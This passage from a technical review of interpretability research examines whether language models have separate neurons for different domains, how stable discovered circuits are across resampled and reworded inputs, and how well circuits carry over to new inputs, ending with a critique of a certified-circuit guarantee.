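The cross-domain overlap of 3.0 per cent is about 60 times what chance would give, since two random sets that each contain 0.1 per cent of the neurons would have a Jaccard index of 0.05 per cent. At the observed overlap, two sets of 2,000 neurons would share about 117 neurons, compared with 2 by chance.

Part of the excess could arise because the important neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers. Suppose that a model has $L$ layers of equal size, that each set contains a fraction $f$ of all the neurons, and that fractions $p_l$ and $q_l$ of the two sets lie in layer $l$. If the neurons are otherwise random, the expected share of each set that also belongs to the other is

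$$f L \sum_l p_l q_l$$

If both sets are spread evenly over the same quarter of the layers, this is $4f$, or 0.4 per cent, and the Jaccard index is 0.2 per cent. The index would reach 3.0 per cent only if both sets lay almost entirely within the same one or two layers, and they are much less concentrated than that. Tasks in different domains therefore share some neurons, perhaps because certain neurons affect the choice of answer in any kind of question.

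The overlap within a domain is also lower than the word "module" suggests. An index of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23 per cent of their neurons, so a domain looks more like several overlapping sets of neurons than a single set that all its tasks use.

The result also depends on how many neurons the experimenter selects. In the table below, the overlaps are averages over the six models, and the accuracy losses come from Qwen2.5-32B with the four domains weighted equally:

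| Share of neurons selected | Overlap by chance | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.03% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Ablating 5 per cent of the neurons causes a within-domain loss only 2.6 times the cross-domain loss, compared with 9 times at 0.1 per cent. The most important neurons are fairly specialised, and the next most important are much less so. A claim that two domains are separate should therefore include the size of the ablated sets.

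### Languages, code and academic subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, found strong separation between languages but not between academic subjects. They studied three smaller models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B). One set of tests used English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The other used multiple-choice questions in quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

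The researchers measured each neuron's average activation size in each of the four domains, then divided each average by the sum of all four to get the neuron's share in that domain. A neuron with averages of 6, 2, 1 and 1 has a share of 60 per cent in the first domain, while one with no preference has 25 per cent in each. They excluded the 0.1 per cent of neurons that were most active overall, then selected the 2 per cent with the highest share in each domain. They set these neurons to zero, measured the loss, and subtracted the loss caused by setting the same number of random neurons to zero.

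| Measure | Academic subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | None | 0.65% to 1.14% |
| Average loss in the neurons' own domain | 12.1 to 18.1 accuracy points | 1.82 to 3.37 nats |
| Average loss in the other domains | 3.1 to 7.6 accuracy points | −0.06 to 0.006 nats |

Ablating the Chinese neurons in Mistral-7B raised the prediction error on Chinese text by 8.58 nats, so the probability the model gave each correct word or word fragment fell on average by a factor of about 5,300. The error on English text rose by only 0.013 nats.

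The subject results are less clear than the paper suggests when it describes the damage matrices as "flat". The average loss in a set's own subject was up to 2.4 times the loss in the others. However, removing the elementary-science neurons harmed every subject, and Armstrong and colleagues report that removing each of the other three sets did similar damage to its own subject and to the others. These neurons matter to the model, since removing them does more harm than removing random ones, but they don't seem to belong to particular subjects.

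A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the models' activations more than 85 per cent of the time. The activations therefore contain information about the subject, but not in neurons reserved for each one. The information could lie in subspaces spread across many neurons, like the functions Saha and colleagues separated by rotation.

The team also tested the language and code sets on 150 school-level mathematics problems written in English. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points relative to the random set, were:

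| Neurons ablated | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |

With 150 problems, the standard error of each difference is roughly 4 to 5 points. The losses from ablating code neurons are too large to be chance, but most of the other differences could be. The baseline is also uncertain because it uses a single random set of neurons. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablating that set raised accuracy from 30.7 to 36.0 per cent, so ablating the code neurons lowered accuracy by 17 points relative to the baseline but only 12 relative to the intact model. Even so, the code neurons do something besides process code. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and code tasks share many neurons.

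Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate sets of neurons form only where the training data consist of different kinds of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, whereas biology and physics questions share most of theirs. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't train any models on altered data or measure what the existing models had been trained on. Much of the separation may be in how the models write a language. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, and removing neurons that help produce Chinese characters would ruin Chinese text and leave English almost unchanged.

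### How the selection rule and the metric affect the result

The selection rule itself reduces the overlap between the sets. A neuron's four shares add up to 100 per cent, so a high share in one domain leaves less for the others. If the shares vary equally, those for any two domains have a correlation of −1/3, even when the differences are pure noise. Two independently chosen sets, each containing 2 per cent of the neurons, would have a Jaccard index of about 0.01. With normally distributed shares and a correlation of −1/3, the expected index is about 0.0006.

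Armstrong and colleagues treat the low overlap index for languages, at most 0.0029, as evidence that the sets are separate. But the index was just as low for five of the six pairs of subjects, never exceeding 0.0015, and they find no modules for subjects. Only biomedicine and elementary science overlapped more, at 0.012 to 0.016. Low overlap is therefore little evidence of whether languages or subjects have separate modules.

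The rule also affects the damage matrix. Neurons with a high share in Chinese are, by definition, not very active on English text, so setting them to zero will usually change little there. The large loss on Chinese text is more informative because the rule didn't guarantee it. It shows that some neurons matter for Chinese and hardly for English, though the model may still need the neurons that all the languages use to process Chinese.

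The two levels also use different metrics. Accuracy changes only when the model's preferred answer changes. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent and the next most likely answer 5 per cent, the ratio is 18 to 1, and its natural log is 2.9 nats. An ablation that reduces this log ratio by 2 nats leaves accuracy unchanged, but a measurement in nats would detect it. Accuracy also stops falling once the model is guessing, whereas prediction error on text can keep rising.

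This makes it misleading to compare the 2.4-to-1 ratio for subjects with the ratios above 500 to 1 for languages. The language ratios come from dividing by a loss close to zero, and in two of the three models the average loss in the other domains was slightly negative. The team measured how ablating the language neurons affected accuracy only on the mathematics problems, where the separation looks less complete. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the English, code or Chinese neurons each lowered accuracy by at least 10 points. The team already used the probabilities of the answer letters to score the subject questions, so it could also report the losses on those questions in nats.

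### Neurons that every task needs

A double dissociation can occur even if both tasks rely heavily on the same neurons, as long as those neurons are in neither of the ablated sets. Ji and colleagues looked for shared neurons directly. They gave a model one prompt each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems, and selected the neurons that were among the most active on all four. They then zeroed more and more of these neurons until the model failed. They define neurons more broadly than usual, including the rows or columns of the attention matrices.

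In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 90 of about 1.2 million neurons reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks. Removing randomly chosen neurons had the same effect only at about 144,000. The team calls the 90 keystone neurons and found similar sets in models from several families, where they typically made up less than 0.2 per cent of all neurons. Repeating the search with different prompts of the same four kinds found largely the same neurons.

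Replacing the activations of these neurons with averages also reduced the Llama model's accuracy to zero. The model therefore depends on the normal word-to-word variation in these activations, and the collapse was not just a reaction to setting them to an unnatural value of zero.

Some of the models that Ji and colleagues describe as losing all their capabilities were less damaged than their benchmark scores make them look. Guessing on a four-option exam should give about 25 per cent, so a score of zero probably means the model stopped producing answers the scorer could recognise. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell to zero, but its prediction error on ordinary web text rose by only about 0.2 nats. In the Llama model, that error rose by 3.8 nats, which is a much more general failure.

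Both of the other studies largely exclude keystone neurons from their sets. Armstrong and colleagues deliberately exclude the most active neurons because removing them harms every domain. The other study uses attribution patching, which gives a low score to any neuron whose activation hardly differs between the two versions of a question, and the activation of keystone neurons varies little relative to its average. Both studies therefore test whether the specialised neurons are separate while the shared ones keep working. The domains could still fail together if something disturbed the shared neurons.

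### Why the two studies can both be right

The two studies tested different things, although they seem to disagree about whether language models have separate neurons for different kinds of thinking. Armstrong's team averaged activations over every word of a question, which favours neurons that respond to its topic and vocabulary. Han's team compared two versions of the same question just before the answer, which cancels most of what the versions have in common and leaves the neurons that affect the choice between them. A model could use the same neurons to read about biology and physics but different neurons to work out answers about falling objects and about someone's feelings.

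The academic subjects also differ from Han's domains, which are meant to be different kinds of reasoning. Subjects are topics, and questions on many topics require the same mixture of reading, recall and inference. The quantitative subjects come closest to formal reasoning, but they include physics and were only one of the four subject groups.

The size of the sets may explain much of the remaining gap. Armstrong's sets contain 2 per cent of the neurons, twenty times the share in Han's main analysis. In Qwen2.5-32B, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain damage fell from 4.7 to 2.6 when the share of neurons ablated rose from 1 to 5 per cent. The highest ratio for academic subjects, 2.4, is slightly below that range, although the two studies use different replacement values and baselines.

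Neither study can show whether larger models are also more specialised. Armstrong's three models come from three different families, so they differ in training data and architecture as well as size. In Han's study, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain damage did not rise steadily with size. It was 6.1 in the model with 24 billion parameters, 11.4 and 12.3 in the two with 32 billion, and 8.5 in the one with 123 billion.

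Applying both selection rules to the same model, with sets of the same size and losses measured in nats, would help distinguish these explanations. The Qwen2.5 family would be convenient to start with, since Armstrong's team used its 1.5-billion-parameter model and Han's team used its 32- and 72-billion-parameter models.

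## Finding the parts again from resampled and reworded inputs

An ablation test shows what a given set of neurons does, but not whether a new sample of inputs would identify the same set. Ji and colleagues checked this for their keystone neurons, but most tests of this kind concern circuits, small subnetworks claimed to carry out one behaviour. Circuits usually consist of edges, the connections through which one attention head or feed-forward layer passes information to a later one.

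To test whether a search finds the same circuit again, the experimenter:

1. draws a new sample of inputs, usually by bootstrap, which means picking inputs at random from the original dataset, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the old one;
2. reruns the whole search, including the step that decides which edges to keep;
3. repeats this many times and calculates the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits (4,950 pairs for 100 circuits);
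4. measures how often each circuit gives the same answer as the full model;
5. returns to the original inputs and changes one other thing at a time, such as the wording, the counterfactual inputs that supply the replacement values, or the settings of the search.

### Resampling circuits in three language models

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran this procedure with 100 bootstrap samples on three standard tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model continues a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to" with the name that has appeared only once. In subject-verb agreement (SVA), it chooses between a singular and a plural verb. In Greater-Than, it completes a year so that it is later than one mentioned earlier. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained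 to follow instructions.

They first measured how much the effect of a single edge varies from input to input in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often about half the mean when they computed the effects exactly, by ablating each edge on each input, and it often exceeded the mean when they approximated them with attribution patching.

Averaging over enough inputs can give a reliable estimate of the average effect despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 1,000 inputs has a standard error of 1.6 per cent of the mean. But even a small error can change which edges the search includes when their scores are nearly equal. Suppose the last edge included has a true average effect 1 per cent larger than that of the first edge left out. If the errors in their estimates are independent, a new sample of 1,000 inputs will reverse their order about a third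 of the time.

The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 under bootstrap resampling, 0.790 for new datasets of the same kind, and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. These averages hide large differences between tasks. In the table, the error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's:

| Task | Model | Index, bootstrap | Index, new datasets | Index, paraphrase | Error, bootstrap |
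|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Greater-Than | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% |
| IOI | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% |
| SVA | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not run | 8% |
| SVA | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not run | 80% |
| SVA | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not run | 75% |

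Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the SVA prompts because those prompts are very simple, so the three averages cover different tasks. On the five combinations that all three tests share, the indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The average error was 30 per cent with new datasets and 15 per cent with paraphrases, but on the shared combinations the figures were 16 and 15 per cent.

Bootstrap samples gave less similar circuits than new datasets did, which is odd because bootstrap samples all come from the same inputs. The error of the IOI circuits in Llama was also higher under bootstrap, at 66 per cent, than with new datasets, at 15 per cent. Something besides the sampling probably differed between the two tests, so the results don't show that resampling matters more than rewording.

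### Unstable mechanisms or poor circuits

A circuit that gives a different answer from the model on 69 per cent of inputs does not explain the model's behaviour, so its instability is weak evidence that the underlying mechanism is unstable. The IOI circuits in the two Llama models were also tiny, with only seven edges each under the standard search settings.

The lower error on Greater-Than may not mean that those circuits are much better. Méloux and colleagues ran the search on Llama Instruct with seven combinations of settings. Five of the circuits contained different edges but had the same error, 20 per cent, and the same KL divergence from the model to two significant figures. In GPT-2 small, an SVA circuit with a single edge had an error of 6 per cent, and another with 21 edges, which did not include that one, had an error of 5 per cent. Perhaps these circuits hardly affect the output,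 and the error mainly reflects what the network does when nearly every edge carries its counterfactual value. Calculating the error of an empty circuit would test this.

The search method may be partly responsible. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the same family of fast methods with ACDC, a slower method that tries removing each edge in turn and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. On a copying task in models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits retained 79 to 99 per cent of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from the fast method retained 2 to 15 per cent.

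The IOI result in GPT-2 small is the most informative of the eight. Its circuits had about 20 edges and an error of 11 per cent. An index of 0.67 means that two circuits of equal size share 80 per cent of their edges, while two random sets of 20 edges from the model's 32,491 have an expected index of about 0.0003. The search clearly finds real structure here, but about one edge in five changes with the sample.

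### Changing the settings of the search

Some changes to the search settings produced circuits with very few edges in common. For Greater-Than in Llama Instruct, two searches differed in how they combined scores across inputs and in which replacement values they used. They found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared three edges, an index of 0.086. For IOI, another pair of circuits shared only one edge, an index of 0.071.

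Two circuits can also have a low index because they differ in size. In the other Llama model, one IOI circuit had 7 edges and another had 448. The larger circuit contained all 7 edges of the smaller one, but their index was only 0.016.

The circuit found also depends on the counterfactual inputs. In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues produced these inputs by adding random noise to the model's representation of the words. The circuits in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise, and their overlap varied most at an intermediate level. An edge that matters when the input changes slightly may not matter when it changes a lot, so changing the noise level partly changes what the search measures.

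Varying many settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits, which used only 464 different edges in total. Only a handful of edges appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits, and half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10 per cent. This looks like a small stable core with a changing periphery. The Jaccard index can't distinguish core edges from peripheral ones, because it counts every edge equally.

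*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also varied the choices an analyst makes, including the ablation method, the metric and the wording. Its circuits scored 0.27 on a measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The circuits are therefore informative, but on this measure they are only somewhat more stable than random ones.

### The 0.8 guideline

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They call this guideline tentative and ask for wider discussion of the threshold. Only one of their eight combinations, SVA in GPT-2 small, meets it, and that circuit seems to consist of a single edge.

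The threshold is harder for small circuits to meet. Replacing one edge in a circuit of seven gives an index of 6/8, or 0.75, which fails, while a circuit of 100 edges can have 11 replaced and still pass. Random sets that each contain 90 per cent of a network's edges would also pass, with an index of 0.82. A high average doesn't rule out that a few unusual inputs would change the circuit. Ruling that out would require a certificate that the circuit stays the same when the dataset is edited.

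The index is easier to interpret alongside its chance level and the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports both for circuits found under different random seeds. On IOI, the median index was 0.53, which does not meet the guideline. But it was 205 times the chance level, and 93 per cent of the smaller circuit lay inside the larger. The circuits differed mostly in size, and the larger was typically about 1.7 times the size of the smaller.

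### More data and better scores

Some of the instability disappears with more data. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) searched for circuits in vision transformers using samples of 8 to 128 images, with 20 searches per class at each sample size. The average overlap between circuits from repeated searches rose steadily with the number of images.

Better scoring also helps. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied the version of attribution patching that averages the slope over several steps along the path between the two inputs. This method multiplies the average slope by the total change in the edge's activation, which gives the wrong score when the activation changes unevenly along the path.

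Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first nine tenths of the path and then rises steadily to 1, and the output is the square of the activation. The true effect is 1. The slope is zero until the last tenth of the path, where it averages 1, so the method estimates an effect of 0.1. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the slope at each step by the change in activation during that step, which gives a total of 1.

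Both methods were tested on four samples of 1,000 inputs each, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The new scores gave circuits that overlapped across samples at least as much as the old ones did, and usually more, while reproducing the model's behaviour about equally well. An inspector who sees a circuit change between samples should therefore try a larger sample and a more accurate score before concluding that the model's mechanism varies.

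### Rewording the prompts

Rewording can be compared with resampling only if both use the same circuit search. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes this comparison in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on the task of rating short texts. Circuits from separate halves of the same data overlapped with Jaccard indices of 0.65 to 0.80, compared with 0.05 or less for random edges. Rewording the instructions gave indices in about the same range, so it changed the circuits roughly as much as resampling the data did.

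Renaming the labels in the prompt as well, such as the word that introduces each text, lowered the index by a further 0.10 to 0.25. In the worst case, the overlap fell to roughly the level found between circuits for different rating tasks. A person would hardly notice the new labels, so it would be easy to leave this change out of a stability test.

Wu and colleagues found even larger differences on SVA, the task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups.

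This may be consistent with the index of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing edges. A circuit averaged over a mixture of templates can be stable simply because the mixture stays the same, and it may not describe how the model handles any one template.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also tested models trained to have few non-zero weights. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but circuits for different tasks did too, so the models had not clearly learned one circuit per task.

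### Different edges with the same function

Two circuits can have different edges and still do the same thing. Testing this requires running each circuit on the inputs used to find the other. Makou and colleagues did so with a task in which the model is given a sequence of random words, followed by the start of the same sequence, and has to continue it. They divided words into four groups by how common they are, added a fifth, mixed group, and ran three searches per group in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

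The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, and the circuits for rare words were larger. But edges found only in the circuits for one group of words also helped with the other groups. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on words from the same group also gave different edges with the same function.

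To check that their procedure could find a difference if one existed, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. The procedure detected the difference in both edges and function. On the copying task, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller differences.

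The result also depends on running only the selected edges. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, and doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in these experiments. Two quite different circuits could then pass the same test because of edges that neither search selected.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) provides another case where the edges vary more than their effect. It uses circuits in Gemma-2-2B to build steering vectors, directions added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Circuits found from different samples of examples had edge overlaps of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, but their steering vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 and changed the behaviour by similar amounts. This is less surprising than the copying result, because each vector averages over many features and hardly depends on any one edge.

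A circuit found on one version of a task doesn't always work on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared the top 5 per cent of edges for different versions of a task and found average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance. In one pair of versions, which asked Qwen2.5-7B to keep track of which items belong together, the overlap was 0.46. On the second version, the circuit found there reproduced 93 per cent of the model's behaviour, but the circuit from the first version reproduced only 39 per cent. In the other direction, the loss was 12 percentage points. Two circuits that share about half their top edges may therefore work almost equally well, or one may fail.

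### Weight masks and reuse

In 2020, Csordás and colleagues had already tested whether a search finds the same parts twice, but they searched for weights instead of edges. To train a mask, they give every weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. Each training step samples several masks and adjusts the probabilities to reward success on the subtask and penalise keeping weights. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

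Two masks were trained for each of 100 combinations of an image classifier and a pair of CIFAR-10 classes. The two masks in each pair had an average Jaccard index of 0.93, well above most of the later results for circuits. But this was an easier test, because the subtask stayed the same and only the randomness of mask training varied.

Even when masks agree, the network may also have other weights that can do the same task. In the networks that added two separate pairs of numbers, the team removed the hidden-layer weights that the mask had selected for one pair and left the input and output layers intact. The networks still got about 90 per cent of that pair's sums right, so other weights could do the same addition.

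That experiment mainly tested whether a network uses the same weights when it performs the same operation on different inputs. The network mostly did not, even though both halves of the task were addition. The team then copied one pair's input and output weights to the other, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks now shared nearly all their hidden weights, which shows that the method can detect reuse when it exists.

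Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult to learn because the network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same weights in the same form. They also found that a network that learned to recognise digits, with the pixels rearranged differently for each task, shared few weights between tasks until it began to run out of free ones. In networks trained on mathematics problems, masks learned from easy problems left out weights needed for harder problems with the same rules.

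Later studies of language models report more reuse. In their review of this work, Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Merullo and others in which two tasks shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. That study counted whole heads, but two tasks can use the same head through different connections, so the higher figure may partly reflect the choice of heads as the parts to compare.

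### Circuit stability and generalisation

If a model has learned a general rule, one might expect it to use the same circuit wherever the rule applies. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* turns this idea into a definition. It first measures the effect of each edge $e$ on a subtask $s$, as the average change in a performance metric $L$ when the experimenter ablates that edge:

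$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),y) - L(M(x),y)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the model and $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without the edge. The paper calls the full list of effects a soft circuit. It needs no cut-off between included and excluded edges, so a small change in score can't add or remove an edge.

A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable on a task if

$$\inf_{S\in\mathscr{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s'\sim S}\big[K(c_s,c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon$$

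where $\mathscr{P}$ is a collection of ways to divide the task into subtasks, and $K$ measures how similar two soft circuits are. The experiments use Spearman's rank correlation for $K$. The definition takes the division with the lowest average similarity, and a larger $\varepsilon$ is stricter, unlike the $\varepsilon$ in Simon's definition of near-decomposability.

The first experiment divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the soft circuits of Gemma-2-2B formed about five groups. Sums with the longer number first were in a different group from sums with the longer number second, and swapping the two lengths could change accuracy by more than 20 per cent. The paper argues that the model hasn't learned that order doesn't matter in addition.

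The number of groups depends heavily on the threshold. All 64 subtasks form one group at 0.4, and most of the groups appear between 0.58 and 0.79. A two-dimensional map of the soft circuits, which uses no threshold, shows similar groups.

Rank correlation also gives little weight to the edges that matter most. Gemma-2-2B has about 79,000 edges, so if two soft circuits agreed exactly on the 200 most important and ranked the rest at random, their correlation would be only about 0.01. The paper partly addresses this by comparing the top 200 edges directly, and finds that subtasks in the same group share many of them.

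The second experiment, on logical expressions, shows why stability alone can't predict generalisation. Adding parentheses to expressions that contain only "not" never changes the answer, but it changed the soft circuits of the model Phi-1.5 and lowered its accuracy by 40 per cent. In expressions that also contained "and", where parentheses could change the answer, adding them again changed the soft circuits, but accuracy stayed about the same. The paper treats the first difference as a failure and the second as correct behaviour, so one has to know which inputs should share a circuit before measuring stability.

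In the third experiment, asking two larger models to reason step by step about sports statements raised both their accuracy and the similarity of their soft circuits across subtasks. The subtasks were random fifths of the dataset, so, as the paper acknowledges, this similarity measures how much the circuits vary between samples, not whether the models use one circuit for different kinds of question.

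The three experiments show that stability and accuracy often change together, but not that instability causes errors. Errors could instead cause instability, because a soft circuit consists of changes in performance. If a model already fails at a subtask, ablating an edge may have little consistent effect, which would lower the correlation with other subtasks. A stronger test would measure stability on short sums and use it to predict the model's accuracy on longer ones before running the model on them.

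## Testing the parts on inputs unlike those used to find them

Experimenters can test a cut on a new kind of input in two ways. They can keep the parts they have and check whether those parts still do the job, or they can search again on the new inputs and compare the two lists. The two tests can disagree:

| | The new search finds the same parts | The new search finds different parts |
|---|---|---|
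| **The old parts still work** | The cut holds on the new inputs | Several sets of parts can do the job, or the search is noisy |
| **The old parts fail** | These parts still matter most, but they are no longer enough | The network probably handles the new inputs differently |

We can learn about the network from either test only if "work" means that the parts reproduce the network's own answers, including its mistakes. This is called faithfulness, which is different from accuracy.

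### Other versions of the same task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* applies both tests to 136 pairs of task versions in three language models. The versions differ in wording, complexity or subject matter. For example, one version of IOI, the task of naming who received an object, mentions two people and another mentions three. The team found a circuit for each version from 600 prompts, then ran it on 200 new prompts from the other version in the pair. They counted a failure if the circuit did worse on those prompts than the other version's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

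In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. Most of the pairs (101 of 136) come from a single task, in which the model reads which item is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The criterion counts any detectable shortfall as a failure, so some of the circuits that failed in the 86 one-way pairs may still work fairly well on the other version.

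Other failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a circuit with no edges. Circuits for positions further apart also overlapped less. The Jaccard index was between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions, but 0.41 for the first and eighth.

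Across all the pairs, however, overlap was a poor predictor of whether a circuit would work on the other version. The median index was 0.54 when both circuits did, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

The fixed-part test is also uninformative if the search data already contained the "new" kind of input. The team showed this by searching on an equal mixture of addition problems and box questions in Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. By contrast, the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Between them, these two separate circuits contained 98 per cent of the mixed circuit's edges. The search had joined two mechanisms, which could not be detected from the mixed circuit's faithfulness scores.

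One remedy is to group the examples by which edges matter on each one, then search for a circuit in each group. For the seven pairs in which neither version's circuit worked on the other version, this mostly separated the two versions. In four of the seven, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different versions. Random grouping produced such a split in two. For the other pairs, grouping by edges was not consistently better than grouping at random.

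### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

A subspace can also seem sufficient until the inputs change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They tested whether the models could predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening bracket, which requires tracking the brackets that are still open.

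An attention layer selects which earlier positions to use by comparing vectors called queries and keys. The team simplified the model by keeping only the directions in which these vectors varied most over 1,000 training sequences. Four directions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's predictions on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the full model was almost always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

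The main directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. These features are often sufficient to find the right partner in a familiar sequence, but the model needs finer distinctions for unfamiliar ones. At depths of 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, the full model did well but a version with eight directions did poorly.

Simplifying a model can also make it look better than it is. In another experiment, the team forced the layer to attend only to its highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

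Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code. Reducing the number of directions in an attention head changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The worst case was a head that seems to copy earlier words. With that head reduced to 16 directions, predictions of repeated words agreed with those of the full model 75 per cent of the time in Java, but as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference.

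Choosing the directions from a wider range of inputs might close some of these gaps. But as Friedman and colleagues point out, a feature can be important on new inputs but account for little of the variance. Any method that keeps only the directions with the most variance risks discarding it. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head or layer at a time in small models, so their experiments don't show how large the problem is for whole circuits in large models.

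### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to find components that don't depend on a few particular examples. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Delete each example from the search data at random, with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search chooses each component.
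4. Include a component if the probability that the search chooses it is above a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if the probability that the search omits it is above $\tau$. A statistical test allows for the limited number of runs.
5. Abstain on the remaining components, which also stay out of the circuit.

In the main image experiments, $\tau$ is 0.95 and the deletion rate is 0.6. There are 50 photographs of each class, so each search uses about 20 of them. A component goes into the circuit if every search selects it but not if only 80 per cent do, though an ordinary search on all 50 photographs might well include it. The team stores the scores for each image, so 1,000 searches take only about 2.4 times as long as one.

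The procedure comes with a guarantee against up to $r$ edits to the search data, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

To see where this comes from, suppose someone edits $r$ examples. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, the random deletions remove everything the edits affected, and the search sees the same data as before. The edits can therefore lower the probability of choosing a component by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. If that probability started above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as

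$$\tau - (1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Solving this for $r$ gives the formula.

With $\tau$ at 0.95 and a deletion rate of 0.6, the logarithmic formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. Covering five edits requires a deletion rate of about 0.89, which leaves each search with fewer than six of the 50 photographs.

This argument proves only that the probability stays above one half, not that it stays above $\tau$. If the search chooses a component 99 per cent of the time, one edit could lower this to as little as 59 per cent. Most searches would still include the component, but the procedure would abstain and leave it out. Anani and colleagues state their theorem as a guarantee that the certified decision stays the same, but their proof covers only the majority decision. The certified circuit could therefore change after an edit that the guarantee is supposed to cover.

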